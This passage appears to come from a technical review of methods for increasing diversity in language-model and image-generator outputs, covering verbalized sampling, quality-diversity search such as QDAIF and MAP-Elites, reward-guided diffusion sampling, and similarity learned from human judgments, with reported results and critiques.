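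In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the embedding diversity of ordinary prompting, with larger gains for larger models. On the poem test, the fully trained model kept about two-thirds of the base model's diversity with verbalized sampling and about a quarter with ordinary prompting. Human raters compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

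| Task | One response per request | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain for jokes, but for poems and stories, asking for probabilities as well seems to have made a real difference.

The effect on quality is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judge, gave lower quality scores when models used the basic prompt, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Versions of the prompt that had the model think first, or that asked for further batches in the same conversation, improved quality in the larger models. In an indirect test of quality, models were fine-tuned on 1,000 mathematics questions written by other models. They averaged 36.1% on three benchmarks when the questions came from verbalized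 sampling, 34.3% when they came from plain lists and 30.6% when the question writer produced one at a time.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) casts more doubt on verbalized sampling. Its tests included simple questions with many known answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers, a plain request for all the answers covered 92.8% of the valid ones, and the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6%. Much of this gap seems to come from the instruction's placement. When the plain request also went into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, its coverage fell to 76.3%. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that verbalized sampling beat plain lists on 40 similar questions. For questions like these, a plain list is probably about as good as verbalized sampling, and it is simpler.

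On a contested question such as car-free streets, someone who asks for five answers with probabilities may see several positions at once. A developer could instead have software pick one of the five according to those probabilities, so that different users get different positions. But the probabilities may not match what residents think. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet give a distribution over US states, the result was close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. If the model did the same with opinions, it would favour whichever side has written more.

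Verbalized sampling is still a hard baseline for evolutionary methods to beat because it takes so little compute. MAP-Elites has to generate and score many candidates to fill its grid, while a prompt can return five varied answers in one call. However, the prompt gives no control over which kinds of answer appear, and the model has no access to what it wrote in earlier conversations.

### Repeated names in fiction

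Character names in stories show why that lack of memory matters. They are also an unusually clean measure of style, because software can count them without embeddings. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Names such as Elara, Elias and Leo kept recurring. With ordinary prompting, two randomly chosen characters from the same model had the same name 7.3% of the time.

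Leo made up 16.6% of the characters in the French stories, but only 0.7% of births in the French civil register. This is a rough comparison with human choices, since novelists don't choose names as parents do, but the gap is very large.

Telling the models to avoid clichéd names did not reduce repetition, which rose slightly but not significantly. Banning each model's 20 most common names did reduce repetition, but other names became common in their place. Gemma 3 27B, for example, used Hemlock 44 times. The models also used more invented names, and the share of characters in the English stories with a name found in a civil register fell from 52% to 20%.

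Speculative naming, the method that worked best, combines verbalized sampling with a memory of the names in the model's earlier stories. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names, then proposes five sets of names with a probability for each set. Software checks how often each name has appeared before. In the strictest version, it rejects any set containing a name that accounts for 2% or more of earlier characters, then picks the most probable remaining set.

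Without the memory, placeholders and verbalized sampling cut repetition by 89% on average. Adding the memory raised this to 95%, so that two random characters shared a name only 0.4% of the time. In English, 44% of the characters still had registered names. The running count works somewhat like the archive in novelty search, since it favours whatever has been rare so far, but it needs no evolution and stores only names. The procedure uses about 3.3 times as many tokens as writing a story normally.

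Readers saw no clear improvement. Three annotators, one of them a study author, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. They found the names from speculative naming more natural in six of the eight comparisons with ordinary stories that had a clear winner, but the ordinary stories more creative in seven of ten. Neither result was statistically significant. The stories also remained about as similar to one another. With a milder version of the method, the average embedding similarity between them fell by only 0.013.

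## Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback: building an archive of varied texts

In 2023, researchers built QDAIF, which uses language models to run a quality-diversity search over short texts. One model writes the candidates, and another judges each text's quality and kind. According to the judge's scores, QDAIF produced good texts of more kinds than simpler methods did. Human readers rated its stories higher than those from a fixed prompt, but they rated its opinion pieces much lower than the fixed prompt's.

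### How MAP-Elites fills its cells

Researchers call the features that define a MAP-Elites grid its descriptors, and the solution stored in a cell its elite. If position is the only descriptor for the car-free question, the grid, or archive, has three cells. Applied to texts, the procedure that Mouret and Clune describe goes like this:

1. Take some seed texts, score them, and put each in the cell for its position.
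2. Pick a filled cell at random and take its elite.
3. Make a changed copy of that elite, or combine it with another one.
4. Measure the new text's quality and its descriptor.
5. If the matching cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring text, store the new text there. Otherwise discard it.
6. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the seeds are a case for exemptions that scores 0.9, a case for broad expansion that scores 0.8 and a defence of current access that scores 0.7. All three stay in the archive, because each competes only with texts in its own cell. The search would discard a new case for exemptions that scores 0.85, even though it scores higher than two of the three archived texts. A new defence of current access that scores 0.75 would replace the old one. With the same three scores and a small β, reward tilting produced almost nothing but cases for exemptions.

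Differences in score between cells have no effect on the archive. Step 2 ignores scores and step 5 compares texts only within a cell, so adding 10 to the score of every text about exemptions would leave the archive unchanged. A reward model that is biased towards one position therefore cannot remove the other positions from the archive.

A text in one cell can still lead to a better text in another. A passage about delivery vans, written to support exemptions, might with a few changes make a good argument for current access. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did. But some cells may stay empty, either because no such solution exists or because the search never finds one.

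Mouret and Clune also note that MAP-Elites is unnecessary if a designer can aim directly at any chosen cell, since the designer can then go through the cells one by one. This is rarely possible with robots, because nobody can tell from a blueprint how a robot will behave, but it is often possible with a chatbot, which will usually write a blunt defence of current access if asked.

### Language models as writer and judge

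Earlier quality-diversity systems needed measurements that software could calculate, such as a robot's height. No simple formula can distinguish a horror story from a romance, so *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) replaced the formulas with questions to a language model.

In the simplest task, the system had to produce varied opinions about eating vegetables and plant-based foods. The researchers wrote three seed texts. One recommends vegetables for their nutrients, one complains about the taste, and one has no opinion.

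New texts come from few-shot crossover, in which the prompt lists three texts from the archive, each after the same line announcing a random opinion piece on the topic. The prompt then repeats the line, and the model continues the pattern with a fourth text. A 13-billion-parameter model from Aleph Alpha generated the texts, with a limit of 50 tokens for an opinion and 100 for a story, so they are only a few sentences long.

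The judge was a 70-billion-parameter model that the researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. To measure quality, the software prompted it with a yes/no question and compared the probabilities of the two answers. If "yes" had a probability of 0.72 and "no" had 0.08, the text's normalised quality score was 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08), or 0.9. The software calculated the descriptor in the same way, with "positive" and "negative" in place of "yes" and "no".

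This gives each opinion a position between 0 (negative) and 1 (positive). The researchers divided that range into 20 cells of very unequal width. Fourteen lie below 0.05 or above 0.95, while a single cell covers everything from 0.2 to 0.5. They did this because the judge's probabilities do not rise evenly as a text becomes more positive. With equal cells, most opinions landed at the two ends and a middle cell stayed empty. However, equal cells gave a better score on stories that ranged from horror to romance. The right spacing seems to depend on the judge and the topic, so someone has to find it by trial.

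### What the experiments found

Besides opinions, Bradley and colleagues tested the method on short stories about a spy and a politician. The descriptor was genre (horror or romance), ending (tragic or happy), or both in a grid of 100 cells. Each run lasted 2,000 iterations, or 5,000 for the larger grid.

"Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback" compared QDAIF with four simpler methods. One always used the three seed texts as its prompt, and another shuffled their order. A third added every new text to the pool of examples, and a fourth kept only the 100 highest-scoring texts. Each method was measured by its QD score, the sum of the elites' quality scores over all cells. The three car-free texts would have a QD score of 2.4. QDAIF had the highest QD score in all four tasks, while the method that kept only the highest-scoring texts did no better overall than the one with the fixed prompt.

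That comparison is biased towards QDAIF, because the judge that guided its search also scored the results. The researchers therefore took five texts from one run of each method and asked six co-authors and colleagues to rate them without knowing which method had produced them. Two people rated each text from 1 to 5 and assigned it to a category. The human QD score, which has a maximum of 1, rewards good texts in each category the raters identified.

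| Task | Quality: fixed prompt | Quality: QDAIF | Human QD score: fixed prompt | Human QD score: QDAIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Stories, by genre | 3.4 | 3.7 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Stories, by ending | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Average | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Five texts per method is a tiny sample. For every method, the researchers also picked texts from cells spread along the scale, so QDAIF got little credit for filling more cells. Even so, the result for opinions is striking, and the judge's question probably explains much of it. The judge was asked about flow and plot for stories, but for opinions it was asked only whether the text was about someone's liking for vegetables and the reasons for it, so a dull or repetitive text could get nearly full marks. One elite with a score of 0.99 says three times, in almost the same words, that vegetables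 are a healthy way to get vitamin K and taste bland.

The search measured variation among the opinions only by sentiment. The elites that Bradley and colleagues print are mostly about taste and health. The archive had no separate cell for the opinion of someone who avoids meat because of how farms treat animals, or of someone who eats it because of a family tradition. Either opinion could share a cell with any other that had the same sentiment. On car-free streets, a sentiment scale would group a shopkeeper worried about deliveries with a wheelchair user worried about access.

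The middle of the scale is even less informative, because either a balanced opinion or a muddled one can get a probability near 0.5 from the judge. In one elite from a middle cell, the author claims to like vegetables and plant-based foods but also not to like them, and this text's quality score was also 0.99.

For poems, the researchers used GPT-4 as both writer and judge. The grid combined five genres with five tones, and GPT-4 rated quality from 1 to 10, so the maximum QD score was 250. The system asked GPT-4 to rewrite a stored poem in a different genre and tone, instead of using few-shot crossover. After 200 iterations, QDAIF had a QD score of 130. Rewriting the same seed poem every time gave 99, and asking for 200 award-winning poems gave 76.

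QDAIF still left some cells empty, including some for limericks. When the researchers named a random genre and tone in each rewriting request, the system could fill the grid. But a baseline that simply asked for a poem of a random genre and tone, with no archive to build on, scored about as well. Mouret and Clune had set aside this case, in which one can aim at a cell directly. QDAIF did better than the baseline with an older version of GPT-4, and rewriting lets a user keep imagery from a poem they like. But when a developer can name the kinds of text and the model can write them on request, most of the gain in variety seems to come from naming them.

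*Large Language Models as In-context AI Generators for Quality-Diversity* (Lim, Flageat and Cully, 2024) uses prompts that target a chosen cell of the archive during the search. Each prompt lists many elites with their scores and descriptors, followed by the target cell's descriptor values and a score about 20% above the best one listed. The model completes the pattern by generating a solution to match. This method beat ordinary MAP-Elites in most of the paper's tests, which used mathematical functions and simulated robots.

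An archive can also produce variety in traits that are not among its descriptors. Bradley and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 solutions to a sorting problem, with efficiency and readability as descriptors. QDAIF produced an algorithm other than bubble sort in 53% of its solutions, compared with 5% when GPT-4 answered the problem afresh each time, and about the same number were correct (77 and 78). Much of this variety may come from the instruction to rewrite the code with a different approach, since both methods filled only six of the nine cells.

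*Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) reports that a newer method, QD-LLM, outperforms QDAIF on QDAIF's own measure, with a QD score 41.3% higher on creative writing.

### Texts that satisfy the judge

The archive keeps whatever the judge scores highest, so a long search also finds the judge's mistakes. Aleph Alpha's *Quality Diversity through AI Feedback*, a blog post about an early version, gives an example in which the task was to write reviews of the film *Die Hard*. Quality was the embedding similarity between a review and the phrase "Movie review for the film 'Die Hard'". By iteration 500, one of the most positive cells held the text "This is review for the movie Die Hard."

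Yes/no questions work better than embeddings. In the opinion task, with the same seeds and method of variation, people rated texts from a search that used questions 3.2 on average, compared with 1.7 for texts from one that used embeddings. But using questions did not make the judge's scores fully reliable. Human ratings generally rose with the scores, except among texts scoring between 0.995 and 1, where the two were unrelated. A search that runs for long enough will push many of its elites into that range.

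Good seed texts were an important safeguard. When Bradley and colleagues replaced the hand-written seeds with texts the model generated, QD scores were comparable, but people's average rating fell from 3.9 to 2.2. Some of the texts contained stray titles or repeated the words of the prompt, and the judge had accepted them.

Newer AI judges also have weaknesses. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings of 100 short stories by people and 100 by language models, without telling the raters which were which. People rated the human and AI stories about equally creative, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The AI judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5. Its surprise scores for the human stories had almost no correlation with people's (0.01).

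A judge that gives every candidate full marks would stall a quality-diversity search, because no new text could beat the current elite and each cell would keep the first text that reached it. In the poem experiment, where GPT-4 gave whole-number ratings, QDAIF replaced the elite half the time when a new poem tied with it, which changes the archive without improving its quality.

Bias within a cell is harder to notice. If a judge tends to score conciliatory writing higher, the elite for current access will be whichever defence concedes the most to the other side. The position would still have its cell, but many of its supporters might not accept the text as a fair statement of their view.

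The judge sorted texts into categories more reliably than it scored their quality. It agreed with a human rater on the category 73% of the time, as often as two raters agreed with each other. When both raters chose the same non-neutral category, the judge agreed with them 95% of the time. GPT-4 had more trouble with poems. It classified one three-line poem as a romantic sonnet and gave it 7 out of 10, though a sonnet normally has 14 lines.

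### Choosing the axes and paying for the search

A quality-diversity search does not reward variation outside its descriptors, and may even reduce it. Bradley and colleagues tested QDAIF on a scale from stories with a heroic spy to stories with a heroic politician. It filled all 20 cells and reached a QD score of 19.6 out of 20. Yet many of the stories dealt only with the hero and neglected the interaction between the two characters, which a writer given this topic would care about.

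Each added descriptor multiplies the number of cells in the archive. Two scales with 20 bins each make 400 cells, and a third makes 8,000. One way to keep the search manageable is to add descriptors partway through. When Bradley and colleagues started with only genre or only ending and introduced the other halfway through, the final QD score was close to that of a search that used both from the start. They suggest that a language model could propose the new descriptors, and other researchers have tried to learn descriptors from human judgments.

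Even a small archive takes many model calls. Each iteration needs one call to write a text, one to judge its quality and usually one for each descriptor. A run of 2,000 iterations with one descriptor takes about 6,000 calls to fill at most 20 cells, which is about 300 calls per text kept if every cell is filled. Each judging call produces only one word, but the model used for judging was five times the size of the one that wrote the texts.

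The expense is easier to justify for a question that thousands of people ask, because they can all use the same archive. A city that wanted good statements of every position on car-free streets could easily afford 6,000 calls. A chatbot that receives a new question every second could not build an archive for each one before answering.

### One writer or several

An archive can contain only what its language model can produce. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared stories from 10 language models with stories by people and found that the human stories were consistently less alike. In Bradley and colleagues' poem experiment with GPT-3.5, one chain of rewrites moved through several genres and tones, but after a certain point every poem began with the same line about emerald fields. These still counted as different kinds of poem in the grid. Using a larger model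 improved quality more than variety. As the model grew from 13 to 30 to 70 billion parameters, human ratings of the stories rose from 3.4 to 3.6 to 4.0, while the QD score showed no clear trend.

An obvious response is to use several different models, which Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) tested in *DEI* on Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer memory. The two descriptors were how much memory a program touches and a combination of its length and survival time. GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each ran a separate MAP-Elites search. After each round, every search sent its best program to the others, which used it as a new opponent and stored it if its cell in their archive was empty.

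The researchers compared this with four copies of one model and with one model working alone. All three setups made nearly the same total number of calls, about 250 per round.

| Writers | Share of cells filled | QD score |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four copies of one model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Running four copies of the same model did not fill more cells than running one, so the wider coverage seems to come from the differences between the models. The programs they exchanged also support this explanation. Of the programs GPT-5.2 received from the other three models, 45% went into cells it had not filled, compared with only 9% of those it received from copies of itself.

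The evidence for the QD score is less clear. One figure caption in the paper lists the four copies as having the highest final score, which contradicts the results table, though four different models filled the most cells according to both. The result for copies also appears to be an average over the four models, so it does not show how the mixture compares with four copies of the strongest one.

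Prose might not benefit as much. In Core War, a simulator decides which program wins, but texts need a judge, and AI judges often favour their own output. According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), this preference remained even when the judge found the compared texts similarly predictable. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses studies in which judges also favoured models from their own family. This bias matters little when one model writes every candidate, because all the candidates get the same advantage. When several models write, those from the judge's family could gradually take over the cells, and the archive would lose the variety that the other models had brought. Combining models also would not remove the habits they share, such as the metaphor of time as a river in the Artificial Hivemind study.

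### Deciding which text a user sees

A trained language model determines how often users get each answer, but with an archive, someone still has to decide which text each user sees. That decision can undo the diversity the search achieved. If the software always returns the highest-scoring elite, everyone who asks about car-free streets gets the case for exemptions, just as they would from a fully collapsed model.

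Choosing a cell at random avoids this, but the frequencies then depend on how someone drew the grid. In the vegetable archive, seven of the 20 cells are for strongly positive texts and seven for strongly negative ones. If all the cells were full, a random choice would give 70% of users a text with a strong opinion, even if most people have mild ones. Bradley and colleagues chose those cells to suit the judge's probabilities and had no reason to consider how common each opinion is. With three cells for car-free streets, each position would get a third of the answers, although the residents split 50/30/20. Software could easily use the residents' proportions instead, but someone would first have to survey the residents.

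Bradley and colleagues mainly intended the archive for a writer who looks through all of it and picks whatever is useful. That works well with 25 poems. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually expects one reply, and could get all three positions only if the software combined the elites into a single answer. Training a model on the archive would put the variety into its weights, but the developer would still have to decide how often each elite appears in the training data.

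## Image generation: reward-guided sampling and diversity learned from human judgments

An image generator steered by a reward can return near-identical pictures because the distribution it should sample from is narrow, or because the sampling procedure copies a few half-finished images and discards the rest. Several methods from 2026 greatly reduce the copying but don't widen a narrow distribution. Quality-diversity search changes the goal, but it needs a definition of what makes two images different, which some researchers have tried to learn from human judgments.

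### How reward guides a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, software mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε in known proportions, for example

x = 0.8 · x₀ + 0.6 · ε

and a neural network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. Rearranging the equation then gives an estimate of the clean image. If a pixel in the mixture has the value 1.0 and the network predicts noise of 0.6, the estimate for that pixel is (1.0 − 0.6 · 0.6)/0.8 = 0.8.

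To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over 30 to 100 steps. The model's early estimates of the clean image are blurry because they average over all the images that could still emerge. The overall layout settles early, well before the details.

Reward guidance usually aims at the same target as RLHF, the reference distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β). Nobody can sample from it directly, so many systems approximate it with sequential Monte Carlo, which works on a population of half-finished images called particles. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the loop, which in a simple form goes like this:

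1. Denoise every particle by one step.
2. Estimate each particle's clean image, score it with the reward model, and give the particle a weight proportional to exp(reward/β).
3. Draw a new population from the old one at random, using the weights as probabilities. Some particles get several copies and others disappear.

With infinitely many particles, the final images would follow the tilted distribution exactly, but a graphics card may have memory for only about 16.

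Suppose there are three particles with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and β is 0.05. Their weights are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 after rounding, the same as the shares of the three car-free answers at that β. The effective sample size, a standard measure of how many particles still count, is

1 / (0.87² + 0.12² + 0.02²) ≈ 1.3

With these weights, three independent draws all pick the first particle 65% of the time. The copies can still diverge if the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, but they usually keep the same layout. *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the method tends to end with descendants of a single particle.

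The loss of variety can be severe. *Test-Time Scaling of Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models with Noise-Rejuvenated Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) measured it with LPIPS, a learned estimate of how different two images look. Sequential Monte Carlo reduced the average difference between images from 0.688 to 0.154 on the generator Stable Diffusion 3 and from 0.605 to 0.187 on FLUX.

### A narrow target or a copying sampler

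In the three-particle example, even a perfect sampler would produce the first kind of image 87% of the time, but each of those images would be a different picture. A copying sampler may instead return one picture many times with small changes.

Copying also removes variety that the target contains. If the three particles had equal scores, each would have a weight of one third, and three random draws would keep all of them only 22% of the time. Later steps cannot bring back a lost particle, so the losses accumulate. The small route-finding transformer similarly drifted to a single route, although every valid route earned the same reward.

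A developer can tell the two causes apart by running the sampler several times from fresh noise. The sampler is copying if the images differ between runs but not within a run, and the target is narrow if every run gives the same kind of image. Changing the reward strength doesn't distinguish the causes, because a smaller β both narrows the target and makes the weights more uneven. *PromptSMC* (2026) found that stronger guidance generally made images match their prompts better but could substantially reduce diversity, a loss that either cause could explain.

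### Sampling without so many copies

*VASR* (Shekhar, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) keeps the copying but makes it less random. With independent draws, a particle that should get one copy on average may get none or three. Systematic resampling lays the weights end to end on a line and picks evenly spaced points, starting from one random position, so each particle gets its expected number of copies, rounded up or down.

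With systematic resampling, three equally weighted particles always survive. With weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, the expected numbers of copies are 2.6, 0.35 and 0.05, and the first particle still takes all three places 60% of the time. Systematic resampling prevents accidental losses, but it can do little about losses that result from the target itself.

In tests, it preserved about 1.5 times as many lineages as independent draws. VASR, which also changes how the weights carry over between steps, was tested on small photographs of ten kinds of object. Results were measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with a reference set and is lower when the two are more alike. VASR reached an FID of 0.132, compared with 0.205 for the best earlier sequential Monte Carlo method in the comparison. Raising the reward strength fifteenfold still cut the number of surviving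 lineages from about 1,500 to about 1,000.

For text-to-image generation, Shekhar and colleagues switched to a variant called VASR-MAX, which gives every spare copy to the highest-scoring particle. This suits a user who wants one good picture, but it means their good reward scores on this task are not evidence of diversity.

Kalaivanan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interacting Particle Guidance for Sampling Reward-Tilted Generative Priors*, do away with copying altogether. In ordinary sequential Monte Carlo, a particle gains weight when its score, tracked over the denoising steps, rises faster than the population's average. Their method moves the particles instead. It computes a push u(x) for each particle from the positions of all the others, and chooses it to satisfy, as nearly as possible,

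∇·u(x) + u(x) · ∇log p(x) + g(x) − average of g = 0

where p is the tilted distribution at that step and g(x) is the rate at which the particle would have gained weight. The first two terms describe how the push thins out or crowds the population around x. When the equation holds, crowding does exactly what the weights would have done, so all particles keep equal weight and none has to disappear.

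Kalaivanan and colleagues tested two versions, IPG and IPG-CV, on filling in the missing right half of cat photographs and on inferring the shapes of 15 proteins from some of the distances between their parts. They compared the results with those of FKC, a sequential Monte Carlo method, and DriftLite, which adds a simpler push but still copies particles. Each method used 16 particles.

| Method | Cats: average difference between samples (LPIPS) | Proteins: average rotation between samples | Proteins with at least one usable structure |
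|---|---|---|---|
| FKC | 0.004 | 0.6° | 7 of 15 |
| DriftLite | 0.013 | 0.7° | 8 of 15 |
| IPG | 0.231 | 122.1° | 13 of 15 |
| IPG-CV | 0.231 | 126.9° | 15 of 15 |

The protein test is especially informative because the right amount of variety is known. Turning a protein doesn't change the distances between its parts, so the target contains every orientation equally, and two random orientations differ by 126.5° on average. FKC's 0.6° must therefore come from the sampler. The new method came close to the correct figure with almost no extra time. Kalaivanan and colleagues acknowledge that it may still have trouble moving particles between widely separated kinds of image. Because the method targets the same tilted distribution, a reward that strongly favours one kind of image will still produce mostly that kind.

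Avoiding copies doesn't guarantee variety either. In *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) keep every particle but pull them all towards the current highest scorer. They show that this corresponds to reward tilting as β approaches zero, the narrowest possible target. Applying the pull at only some denoising steps preserves more variety, and they report a better trade-off between reward and diversity than with sequential Monte Carlo.

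To aim for a wider range of images, a method has to optimise for difference between the images in a set. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) introduces SatisDive, an algorithm that does this without an archive. It optimises reward and diversity together and gives each more weight while it is below a cutoff, so an image that is already good enough gains less from a higher score. Late in the process, though, it replaces images that seem unlikely to reach the reward cutoff with copies of better ones.

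### Learning what counts as different

An archive can also preserve diversity, but someone has to choose the descriptors that define it. *Evolve to Inspire* (2025) describes an attempt to use QDAIF for images, with a vision-language model as judge and a grid of features such as detail and style. The judge's ratings were too coarse and inconsistent to guide the search, and choosing suitable axes for the grid was a burden for users.

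*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023) learns the axes of diversity from human judgments of similarity. A person sees a reference image and two others and picks the one more like the reference, so nobody has to name the features that matter.

For each image, a network called CLIP, which also measures how well pictures match texts, supplies 512 numbers. A learned linear projection reduces them to two, so each image becomes a point on a plane. If a person judged image 2 to be more like image 1 than image 3 is, training reduces

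max(0, m + D(1, 2) − D(1, 3))

where D is the distance between two points and m is a margin. Suppose m is 0.5, images 1 and 2 are 1.0 apart, and images 1 and 3 are 1.2 apart. The loss is 0.3, and training moves the points until image 3 is at least 0.5 farther from image 1 than image 2 is.

The two coordinates become the descriptors of a 20 × 20 MAP-Elites grid. Each stored solution is the random noise the diffusion model starts from, and the search varies it by adding more noise. Quality is the CLIP score for how well the finished image matches the prompt. Judgments about early images may not apply well to later, better ones, so the software retrains the projection four times in the first half of the search and re-sorts the stored images.

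The axes are interpreted only after the fact. For the prompt "an image of a bear in a national park", one direction in the archive ran from large bears to small ones, and another from rocky landscapes to green ones.

In a simulated robot arm task, software that knew the arm's true final position made the judgments instead of humans. Across all solutions the search found, the QD score was 72.5 with the descriptor learned from judgments, 74.8 with the true position, and 53.0 with the best descriptor learned without judgments. In a maze task, the descriptor learned from judgments scored only slightly higher than those learned without them (42.0 against 40.0).

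The image search's 10,000 similarity judgments came from DreamSim, a model trained on about 20,000 human judgments, so no people took part in this search either. For each of 100 simple prompts, the search generated 2,000 images and could keep up to 400. The first baseline also generated 2,000 images and kept the 400 with the highest CLIP scores. The second did the same but chose each starting noise to be far from the previous one.

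| Method | Match with the prompt (CLIP) | Average distance between images (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|
| Best by CLIP score | 67.64 | 0.405 |
| Best by CLIP score, spread-out noise | 67.87 | 0.412 |
| Quality Diversity through Human Feedback | 68.47 | 0.517 |

DreamSim was used both to train the descriptor and to measure the result, so the second column favours the new method. The user study is better evidence. For each prompt, 50 online workers compared two grids of 16 images without knowing which method had produced them. They found the new method's images more diverse 66.7% of the time and the first baseline's 24.8% of the time, and they preferred the new method's images by 58.4% to 31.9%. With prompts that combined two objects, such as "a brown car and a red clock", they also judged the new method's images more accurate, by 52.8% to 40.6%. A more varied set is more likely to include an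 image with the right colour on each object.

Neither baseline selected for variety among the images it generated. In Ding and colleagues' printed example, their 16 images come evenly from across the archive, while the baseline's are the highest-scoring ones. If the workers saw grids like these, some of the difference came from how the images were selected rather than from the search.

In *Diversity from Human Feedback*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method at the same time. They ask which two of three solutions are most alike and which two differ most, though software again answered in place of people. They report better results than Ding and colleagues' method on simulated walking robots.

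### Archives without a grid

Two learned numbers cannot capture every way images differ, but five numbers, with the same 20 divisions per axis, would make 3.2 million cells. Keeping the number of cells fixed doesn't help much, because each cell then covers so much space that small changes to an image rarely move it into a new one.

Janmohamed, Correia and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Generative Landscape of Diffusion Models*, use all 768 numbers that DreamSim produces for an image and no grid. They score each image in their archive by its average distance to the nearest images of higher quality, so an image stays in the archive if it is very good or if no better image resembles it. On its own, this rule also kept failures that were novel, such as a live turkey when the prompt asked for a roast one. The researchers therefore reject any image whose CLIP score is below a threshold.

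They also replaced random changes to the starting noise with changes in the directions that most affect the diffusion model's internal features. The table shows averages over 36 prompts, with 2,000 images generated for each. FID here compares the generated images with real photographs.

| Method | FID | Images kept | Average distance between images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janmohamed and colleagues | 81.9 | 62.7 | 0.47 |
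| Quality Diversity through Human Feedback | 122.2 | 48.8 | 0.28 |
| MAP-Elites with a fixed number of cells | too few images | 6.9 | 0.31 |
| Optimising the CLIP score alone | 163.7 | 64.0 | 0.15 |

The researchers also tested their archive with new random noise each time instead of evolution, and got an FID of 100.1. This is better than the result from Ding and colleagues' method, even though that method used the improved way of changing the noise. So a good rule for choosing among ordinary samples may provide about half of the gain, and evolving them the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the two archives use different image features as well as different rules.

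These numbers depend on automatic measures, which can count failures as variety. One rival method scored well for diversity partly because it produced dogs when prompted for a glass of orange juice.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, remove the cells from the goal itself. They treat each solution as a lamp in the space of descriptors, with a brightness equal to its quality and a glow that fades with distance. A set of solutions is good if it lights up the whole space. The exact calculation is difficult, so their algorithm, SQUAD, maximises an approximation:

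Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢ fⱼ) · exp(−dᵢⱼ² / γ²)

Here fᵢ is the quality of solution i, dᵢⱼ is the distance between the descriptors of solutions i and j, and the second sum covers all pairs. Two identical solutions of quality 0.9 have a total of 0.9, so the duplicate adds nothing. If their descriptors are γ apart, the total is 1.47, and at 2γ it is 1.78. Unlike expected reward, this objective makes the value of one output depend on the others. A larger γ gives more variety and lower average quality.

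SQUAD follows the slope of this formula directly. In one test, the task was to use StyleGAN2, an older image generator, to produce portraits of a film noir detective that varied in seven respects, including expression, pose and hair colour. SQUAD scored 151.3 on a combined measure of quality and variety, and the best rival scored 99.3. Dominated Novelty Search, the rule behind Janmohamed and colleagues' archive, scored zero because the average quality of its images was not positive. This fits Janmohamed and colleagues' finding that the rule needs a quality threshold.

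SQUAD works only when software can calculate how a small change to a solution affects its quality and descriptors. Someone still has to choose the descriptors. In the portrait test, the researchers wrote them as short texts for CLIP to compare with the images.

### Whose sense of similarity?

DreamSim's training data, NIGHTS, contains 20,019 sets of three computer-generated images. *LipSim* (2023) explains that one image in each set is the reference, and people chose which of the other two was more similar to it. All three are separately generated pictures of the same kind of thing, so the model learned mostly from differences in how that thing looks. These judgments contain little information about whether two images differ in what they mean to someone.

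Pooling the judgments loses more. Suppose the prompt is "a wedding" and the reference shows a Hindu ceremony at sunset. One alternative shows a Christian ceremony at sunset, and the other a Hindu ceremony at noon. If 70% of people go by the light and 30% by the ceremony, the average of Ding and colleagues' loss is

0.7 · max(0, m + Δ) + 0.3 · max(0, m − Δ)

where Δ is the distance to the other sunset minus the distance to the other Hindu ceremony. The minimum is at Δ = −m, exactly where it would be if everyone went by the light. A 51/49 split would have the same effect. The loss that Wang and colleagues prefer uses the Bradley–Terry formula, so a narrow majority would produce only a small gap, but it too fits one shared idea of similarity to everybody.

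In the resulting archive, Hindu and Christian weddings in the same light could fall into one cell, which keeps only the image with the higher CLIP score. The archive might then show weddings at every hour of the day but only one kind of ceremony. Its QD score and the average distance between its images would not reveal the loss, because both depend on the same measure of similarity.

The simplest improvement is to ask a more precise question. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) asked people to judge one named aspect at a time, such as lighting, colour tone or scene geometry, and let them answer that they couldn't tell. With this approach, someone again has to list the aspects, and people who care about the ceremony would need a say in the list.

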